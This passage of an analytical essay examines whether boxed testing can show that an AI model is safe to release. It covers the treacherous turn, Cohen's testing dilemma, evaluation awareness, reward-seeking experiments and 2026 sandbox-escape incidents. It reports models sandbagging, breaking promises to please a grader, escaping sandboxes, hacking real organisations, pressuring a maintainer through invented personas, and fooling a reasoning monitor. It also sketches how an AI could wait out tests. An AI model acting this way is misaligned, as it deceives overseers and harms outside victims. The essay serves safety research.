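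The flaw-finding tools are a closer match for dangerous AI than encryption is, because they help both attackers and defenders, while encryption mainly protects people. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They are calm about AI and jobs because they expect adoption to be slow, but they concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

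### Using the time before an ability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains why limits on access weaken over time. Although training the best model gets more expensive every year, reproducing what last year's best model could do gets cheaper. If it costs $1 billion to give an AI some dangerous ability for the first time, and the cost falls by 80% each year, the same ability will cost $8 million after three years and $320,000 after five.

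Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The preparations that she, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest are mostly unglamorous:

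| Danger | What people could do before the ability spreads | Where it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computers | Use the best AI to find and fix flaws, train the staff of power grids and hospitals, plan for recovery | A small clinic may have nobody to install the fixes |
| Engineered diseases | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses | One careless supplier can undo the screening |
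| Phishing | Improve email filters and browser warnings, train users | A well-written message from a hijacked account looks genuine |

Toner supports keeping new models private for a while, because that gives the world more time to prepare. She also wants better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming, so that people can start preparing earlier. Those who would restrict AI and those who would adapt to it have much less to disagree about if the restriction is short and the preparation is serious.

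Governments may not make the effort to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government has done little so far. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily than thousands of hospitals can replace their software. If the preparations don't happen, advising people to adapt in practice means releasing the AI and hoping it does no serious harm.

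### What people can't adapt to in time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the open letter in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He agrees that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and he opposes banning them. But he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years at best.

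His comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, only partly supports him. Regulators approved the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but vaccinating most of the world took far longer, and millions of people died in the meantime.

Preparations work if people can finish them before a dangerous ability spreads. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an official British estimate that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Seven months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but a similar lag in biology would be too short to develop, manufacture and distribute a new vaccine.

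People can partly get round this by preparing before the ability exists. Masks, better ventilation and screening DNA orders are useful against viruses nobody has designed yet. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making them. She also warned that her strategy may fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive together, and somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

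Her argument deliberately leaves out the danger that an AI itself takes control. People have often adapted to criminals getting new weapons, but they have never had to adapt to something more intelligent than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, and think that stronger infrastructure would also protect people against an AI with bad goals. That seems right for the medicine designer if it escaped, since it would still have to get its order past a supplier. But a superintelligence could look for weaknesses the defenders had overlooked, and might find them before the defenders did.

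Publishing a model's weights makes any such mistake permanent. According to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI*, the letter's signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests. Amodei therefore wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. He says the tests would work only if they were global, which means China would have to take part.

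Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend open releases, cautiously and for now, and say that governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Governments could do that for vaccines, subsidies or the rules for future models, but not for a model that a million people have already downloaded.

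## Whether tests in the box can show that release is safe

Testing an AI in a box means using its behaviour there to predict its behaviour outside. Engineers test bridges in the same way, and a bridge that holds forty lorries in a trial will hold forty the next morning. Unlike a bridge, an AI may be able to tell that it is being tested, and it may have something to gain by behaving well until the test is over.

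### The treacherous turn

Bostrom named this problem in his 2014 book. In his story, reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless lorries and military drones cause accidents for years, but each smarter generation causes fewer. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer. Some researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, and it becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent. They release it, and it destroys humanity.

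The reasoning behind the story goes like this:

1. The AI has goals that conflict with those of its keepers.
2. For now, they could switch it off or retrain it.
3. It understands this, and it also understands that they will give it more freedom if it behaves well.
4. It therefore behaves just as an AI with good goals would.
5. The keepers find nothing wrong, so they release it or make it more powerful.
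6. Once they can no longer stop it, it has no reason to keep pretending.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes a passage in which Bostrom calls good behaviour in the box a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a step that helps with almost any final goal. Friendly and unfriendly AIs would both behave well, so good behaviour doesn't help the keepers tell them apart. Tests in the box are still useful because they can catch a dangerous AI that is clumsy, but they can't show that release is safe, because a dangerous AI that is careful could pass them.

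The argument depends on the AI's goals conflicting with ours, and Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has given one reason to expect that. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he said that an advanced AI trained by reinforcement learning would probably be very good at getting reward. The surest way to keep getting the most reward is to take control of whatever provides it and remove anyone who might interfere. His argument assumes that the AI can form theories about the world at least as well as people can, that it doesn't rule out tampering with its reward as a way to score highly, and that it is trying to maximise reward. Training might instead produce an AI that has learned habits that happened to earn reward but never thinks about reward.

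The AI must also understand its situation well enough to know that people are judging it and what they will do if it passes. It must be patient enough to give up what it could grab today for something bigger later. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and others expect any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, so they consider AIs that plan far ahead particularly dangerous.

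Cohen has proposed a box in which an AI would gain nothing by waiting for release. A person sits in a sealed room with the AI. To leave, she presses a button that ends the AI's current episode before the door opens. The AI cares only about the reward it earns within the episode, so nothing that happens outside the room matters to it, including its own release. Cohen thinks people could build this, though it would be inconvenient for a business that wants its AI to deal with customers all day. The builders would still need a way to check that training had produced an AI that cares about nothing beyond the episode.

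How much the medicine designer's keepers should worry about a treacherous turn depends on what kind of AI it is. If it only ranks molecules, and nobody has trained it to pursue goals for longer than a few seconds, two years of good results are decent evidence that release is safe. If it is a general-purpose agent that has read most of the internet and learned to run research projects lasting months, it may have the understanding and patience that a treacherous turn requires.

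Bostrom also describes a turn that involves no pretence at first. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years it does this by giving good advice and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests would have correctly shown that the AI sincerely wanted to please, but testers would have been wrong to assume that it would always do so in the same way.

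In his strangest variant, the AI fails its tests on purpose. It expects its makers to replace it with a new AI that has similar goals, so it malfunctions in a way that teaches them a false lesson and leads them to trust the next one more. This would take extraordinary foresight, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for it.

### Dangerous or uninformative

Cohen, Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors presented the problem as a dilemma for regulators in the journal *Science* in 2024. In its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Cohen's research centre, CHAI, asks how testers can find out whether an AI would try to get round human control without giving it the chance to do so.

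If testers give the AI a real chance to misbehave, it may take it and succeed. If they give it a fake one, such as a sandbox that looks like the open internet, the AI may notice and behave well because it knows that it will be released only if it passes. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that hundreds of papers could show fakes working perfectly on the most advanced agents for years, yet none of that research would apply to the first agent that sees through them.

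He and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Their dilemma applies only to long-term planning agents that are capable of escaping human control. These agents are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. Testers can safely give a weaker agent a real chance to escape, because it will fail. Cohen makes an exception for AIs that only imitate people, because he expects them to stay roughly as capable of advancing a goal as the people they imitate. He also thinks some long-term planners could be "magnificent", but nobody knows how to make one reliably.

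In 2024 Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid". They were technically reinforcement learners, but they got most of their ability from imitating human text. Laboratories have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning and sell agents that work on one task for many hours. These agents are closer to the kind Cohen had in mind than anything he could have tested then, though that doesn't mean they could permanently escape human control.

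The dilemma also applies only to tests of behaviour. Testers who could read an AI's plans from its internals wouldn't have to offer it any chance to escape. Even in a behavioural test, they could offer an opportunity when the AI can't tell whether it is real or fake, and that uncertainty might deter it from trying to escape.

Testers can also give an AI a real opportunity to do something wrong on a small scale. They might give the medicine-designing AI access to a bank account containing £100 and see whether it takes the money. This would catch an AI that steals at the first opportunity, but not one that leaves the money alone because it has larger ambitions.

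### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether testers could guarantee that a superintelligence is harmless, even with a perfect box and unlimited time. They answer with a theorem about computer programs in general. It builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, you could write a contrary program that would read the code of any program, use the predictor to check whether that program would stop if given its own code, and then do the opposite. Given its own code, the contrary program would run for ever if the predictor's answer was that it would stop, and stop if the answer was that it would run for ever,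 so the predictor would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can look at any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T with an input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
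4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. So you could find out whether T stops by asking Harm about HaltHarm. That would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program whatever, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single method can check every possible program. A particular program may still be checkable, and a developer only has to judge the one it wants to release. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no method can tell for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. Programmers still prove that particular sorting programs are correct, partly because they write them in a way that makes the proof possible.

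Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such problems are with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared in 2021, the best program found with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains impossible to solve.

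The theorem also depends on the paper's definition of containment, which requires the controller to block every harmful program and allow all the others. A more cautious controller could block anything it couldn't prove safe. It would block many harmless programs, perhaps nearly all of them, but no theorem rules it out. A time limit would also help, because if the keepers stop every program after a billion steps, they can find out whether T finishes in time by running it.

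Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that approximate methods can make the error rate very small, though never zero, and that people already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that this helps with a superintelligence, which could run any code and would take the state of the whole world as its input. They are probably right that nobody could verify such a system today. No one can precisely define harming people, let alone prove that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters will never do it. But these difficulties are practical and don't depend on Turing's results.

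### How well models recognise a test

The treacherous turn requires an AI that can detect when it is being tested, and researchers can measure this ability. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of AI models taking tests and 333 of models doing ordinary work for users. They showed these to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a benchmark or from real use. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well on one could work badly on another.

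The reported score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Stronger models have come out since.

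Li and colleagues also found that every judge model, whichever company had made it, rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. In a separate experiment with six models, 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the conversation. Some of what looks like test awareness in such measurements may therefore be a reaction to writing style, and the scores above aren't corrected for it.

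A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would have a strong reason to hide that it had recognised the test.

Some models bring up being tested without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often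 that the results weren't reliable.

An AI that knows it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as tests of character. The medicine designer might deliberately do badly if its keepers test whether it can design a pathogen. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did something similar on a smaller scale. It obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

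### Behaving well for the grader

Safety tests can be misleading even if the AI has no secret plan. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and the model may learn to do whatever it predicts will score well. Usually that is also what the developer wants, so such a model is hard to tell apart from one that has learned to do what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

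Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs, out of about 300 for each copy, in which it broke its word:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
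| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it expected to score well. Before it read any of the documents, it broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so the change in its behavior came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

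They also tried preferences that have nothing to do with morals, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks and four stages of training, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed much less.

This makes tests less trustworthy, and in one respect the problem is worse than in Bostrom's story, because it doesn't require an AI with long-term goals or a wish to escape. A model like the late version of o3 would probably do well on an honesty test if it worked out that honesty was being scored. The keepers would learn very little from that score about what it would do when nobody was grading it.

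The results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions that had not yet been trained to be honest. A finished product may behave better. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training for ability can push a model in this direction without anyone intending it.

### Reading the model as well as watching it

If a model's behaviour can mislead testers, they can look inside the model. A common tool is the linear probe, which takes the numbers inside a model as it reads a text, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for tests and low for real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that such probes could tell the two apart in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer of each. At an AUROC of 0.7, a probe given one text from a test and one from real use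 would score the real one higher about three times in ten.

Probes can also find things that a model doesn't mention. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor found signs that the model was thinking about its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading.

Li and colleagues list several teams who turned down a model's internal signals linked to test awareness and saw its behaviour in safety-related situations change. The medicine designer's keepers could run the same test twice, once normally and once with its suspicion of being tested turned down. If it ordered genetic material only in the second run, they would have important evidence that it behaved well in the first because it suspected a test. If it behaved well in both, they would have learned less,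 because they might not have removed all of its suspicion, or they might have changed the model in some other way.

Researchers have shown that probes can detect test awareness, for which they have thousands of labelled training examples. But nobody has a collection of real AIs that planned for years to betray their keepers, so researchers have to use models in which they have planted bad behaviour. A plan that an AI arrived at by itself might look quite different inside. Outside testers also can't usually see the internals of a closed model, so they would have to trust the developer's report of what the probes found.

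### Tests that look like real work

Another answer is to make tests so realistic that the AI can't tell it is being tested. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 to build tests from real conversations by deleting the old model's last reply and having a new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried a version of this, replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. The original model's style still affected the judges' scores. This shows that rewriting the end of a conversation leaves traces of the original model, but not that models recognise such tests as tests.

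Whether a test looks real to a model can depend on how the model is asked. When GPT-5.4 was asked the purpose of conversations based on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work, it almost always said the purpose was practical, but when asked where the same conversations had come from, it almost always identified them as tests.

Realistic tests might help even if they aren't perfect, because an AI that plans to escape has to consider that an opportunity may be fake. Suppose the AI thinks there is a chance *q* that an opportunity is real. It would gain *G* by escaping and lose *C* if testers caught it trying. Trying is worthwhile only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. If the keepers stage 99 fake opportunities for every real one, and the AI can't tell them apart, *q* is 1% and *G* has to be more than 99 times *C*.

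But the AI doesn't have to recognise most tests. It could behave well by default and wait for a sign that testers can hardly ever fake, such as a long record of news events that later turn out to be true. Suppose the sign appears in one in ten real opportunities to escape, but only one in 10,000 fake ones. When the AI sees it, *q* jumps from 1% to about 91%, and the AI would try to escape even if getting caught were nearly ten times as bad as escaping was good. Yet its AUROC could be as low as 0.55, because nine in ten real opportunities would lack the sign and the AI would only be guessing about those. So a low score for test awareness is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an AI that is waiting for such a sign.

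Højmark and colleagues changed the AI's beliefs, which avoids having to stage a convincing scene. They chose that method partly because models became suspicious of simpler ones. When the instructions stated the grader's preference, some models took it for a trap, and GPT-5.5, suspecting a test, wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Planted beliefs worked better, and a search of the results found no clear case of a model doubting them. As a check, the researchers tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it struggled with the one trained to please users. They aren't sure the method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that their beliefs have been altered.

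### Learning from models too weak to deceive well

Developers can also study AIs that are dangerous in small ways and bad at hiding it. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would make the promise, break it, and deceive the supervisor, which a subtler model might have left out.

Weak systems can show that a problem is real long before it is dangerous. The computer scientist Charles Ofria once evolved simple digital organisms, which were short programs that copied themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test, while still copying in the main population. They did this without goals or understanding, because Ofria's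 test had selected the ones that behaved differently while he was checking.

Cohen objects to evidence of this kind because methods that work on AIs that can't recognise a test may fail completely on those that can. The results for o3 give him some support. In the promise experiment, the grader's wishes changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A developer who tested only the weaker, early version would have badly underestimated the problem in the stronger one, although both came from the same training run.

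However, the grader's growing influence on coding style was already visible in the intermediate stages of training, so a developer who measured it throughout would have had some warning and a good reason to stop and investigate. If the measured influence had stayed flat, the developer would have had a much weaker reason to release the next model, because it would see the same result if the model had learned to recognise the measurement.

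## Whether the box holds

Testing an AI in a box is of little use if it gets out before its keepers finish. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no general method can contain every possible program, but the keepers only need one box to hold one AI for a limited time, and whether it will is a practical question. The medicine designer might persuade a keeper to release it, or it might escape through a flaw in its sandbox. The evidence about keepers comes from a role-playing game and some experiments on persuasion, while most of the evidence about sandboxes dates from 2026, when several failed.

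### A game that looks impossible to lose

In Yudkowsky's AI-box game, two people chat by text for two hours, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a player's account, sets out the main rules. The AI wins if the gatekeeper types that it is out. Otherwise, the gatekeeper wins when the time is up, but has to keep talking until then. The AI may make threats within the story but can't offer real bribes or threaten real harm, and a release by trickery doesn't count.

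Many people couldn't see how a gatekeeper could lose. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes a reader who proposed typing "No" every few minutes while browsing other web pages. Another reader didn't see why anyone would take the AI seriously "when there's $10 to be had".

After Yudkowsky won two games in 2002, people began offering him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a web page about the games, he played three more, won the first and lost the other two. He stopped in 2005, saying the losses had turned him into something he didn't like.

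Five games are too few to show how often gatekeepers give in. If every game had the same chance of success, three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The games also differed in their stakes, and both of Yudkowsky's losses came at the end, when more money was involved. Money may strengthen a gatekeeper's resolve, but if three wins and two losses were put in random order, the losses would still come last one time in ten. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later admitted to having been curious about the methods and indifferent to the stakes, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

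Other people's games have had mixed results too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also played the AI against the highest bidders and lost both games. One of those opponents paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if they had lost.

Yudkowsky's rules forbid the players to reveal what they said unless both agree, and he has never published a transcript of a win. He may have found an argument that would work on the keeper of a real AI. Or he may have argued that losing would make people take AI risk more seriously, which could be a good reason to lose a game but not to release a dangerous AI. The games show only that some people who had to keep refusing for just two hours gave in to another human. A real keeper would have much more to lose, but might face a far more persuasive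 AI for much longer.

### How persuasive AI has become

Researchers have since measured AI's persuasiveness directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters at changing opinions. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, whose careers had typically included about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also better at getting people to give real money to charity.

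These are average effects on people who had little to lose by agreeing. Persuading a keeper to release an AI is much harder than changing someone's opinion, because the keeper has to break a rule while knowing what might follow. But the AI could succeed by persuading a single keeper who is more susceptible than average, such as one who is lonely, in debt or already half convinced.

### Whether training the gatekeepers would help

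None of these experiments involved persuading people whose job was to refuse. Debaters and canvassers practise persuading others, which may not make them harder to persuade.

Training would probably help somewhat. Keepers could learn to recognise flattery, invented emergencies and appeals to pity, just as bank staff learn to recognise common frauds. They could also practise ending the conversation as soon as the AI mentions its release, which Yudkowsky's gatekeepers weren't allowed to do. But nobody can teach a defence against an argument that no human has thought of, and because the games are secret, future keepers can't study the arguments that have worked.

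How the keepers are organised may matter more than how well they resist. Suppose each has a 1% chance of giving in. If any one of 50 keepers can open the box, the chance that somebody does is about 40%. If opening it takes two particular keepers who decide independently, the chance is one in 10,000. Two people who hear the same clever argument don't decide independently, so one of them should never talk to the AI.

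### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of the company's sandboxes in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what they could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

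The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. These are the main dates from that account and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another on an internal server | Did not notice |
| 26 May | Got onto the internet without permission | One team saw some of this at about that time, but the people who later led the response did not grasp its significance |
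| 26–27 June | Took control of the internal server | Investigated an alert, then advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Noticed unusual activity and began stopping the tests |

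OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day. By then, about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw an agent on the internet without permission, and they had taken almost six of those weeks to open a security incident. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, harshly criticises the delay, saying the security team acted only when the server crashed, and then only put on "a band-aid".

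At Hugging Face the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, copied four private collections of code and saw a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in were among those 198. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking for days because they thought the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the effort gained them nothing. They also urged one another on. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

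The delay counts against the nested box that Babcock and colleagues recommend, because that design relies on somebody acting when the alarm goes off. An alarm went off on 27 June, two weeks before the main break-in. The people who answered it traced the activity to the right test and let it run, without any AI persuading them to.

### Real companies taken for practice targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In all three, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was actually open because Anthropic and the company that built the tests had misunderstood each other, so the box failed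 without Claude breaking out of it.

Each incident involved a different model, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, one of them belonging to a security company, and Claude used what it got there to go further into that company's systems.
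- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In a later assessment, it was more critical of the models and disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems in January 2026. Anthropic now thinks the models were biased towards believing they were in a simulation, because that belief let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

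The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers reran it from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw. Making the environment look more real made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it.

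In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is still unacceptably high.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents. Most would have, but one kind of monitor, an AI that reads a model's reasoning, would have missed Mythos 5. The model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated, even though an automatic gatekeeper has no loneliness or debt to exploit.

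These failures were rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But companies test their models so often that rare failures add up. If each run had a one in 20,000 chance of going wrong, a company that did 100,000 runs would have a more than 99% chance of at least one incident.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity task with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

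AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, so this wasn't an escape. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems.

The worst case is the nearest thing so far to a real AI-box game. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where a human maintainer had to approve it. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

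One refusal proves no more than one of Yudkowsky's wins, but the maintainer had an advantage that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers lacked. Software maintainers routinely check strangers' code before accepting it, so saying no was part of the job and took no unusual strength of will.

AISI also caught its incident sooner than the two companies did, through better alarms or better luck. The activity began on 25 July, monitoring detected it on the 28th, and staff had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Outsiders often noticed nothing either. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the intrusion. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a milder case from the same month. On 18 July, a Claude model that was practising tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia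 police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, when they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

### Leaving the door open on purpose

All these incidents were accidents, so they can't show how often a model would leave a faulty sandbox if it had the chance. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic. Claude models were given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something that would help, such as a password or a file, left outside. The test used 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

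Recent models reached outside the box in a fifth to a third of the scenarios. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports that they misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox much less often. One was to tell the model what kind of sandbox it was in and give it six rules, including to stop and say so if the task needed something it didn't have. Faisal reports that this reduced the behavior by between 68% and 96%, depending on the model. Giving models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also helped. When O'Rahilly and Kaviani combined both measures with an automatic check on each action, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

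The wording of the task affected the rate more than pressure to finish it did. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

This fits the accidents quite well. OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had solved. Anthropic's had targets they couldn't reach, and some of AISI's had instructions that wrongly implied that the task was impossible without going out of bounds. An agent that can report being stuck has less reason to look for a way out.

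But rules and reporting tools make the AI less inclined to leave the sandbox without repairing the sandbox itself, so they improve alignment more than containment. If a model reaches outside 30% of the time, a 96% cut reduces that to 1.2%, or 12 times in every 1,000 such situations. The rules also work on models that overstep to finish a task. An AI planning a treacherous turn would follow all six rules for as long as that suited its plan, and so would score very well on Siren.

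### Careless boxes or ordinary ones

The events of 2026 can be read as tests of bad boxes. Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in those conditions attacked real targets. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's sandboxes were stricter, but they connected to a shared server that was online. Green notes that the company hadn't fixed a flaw that had been public for weeks.

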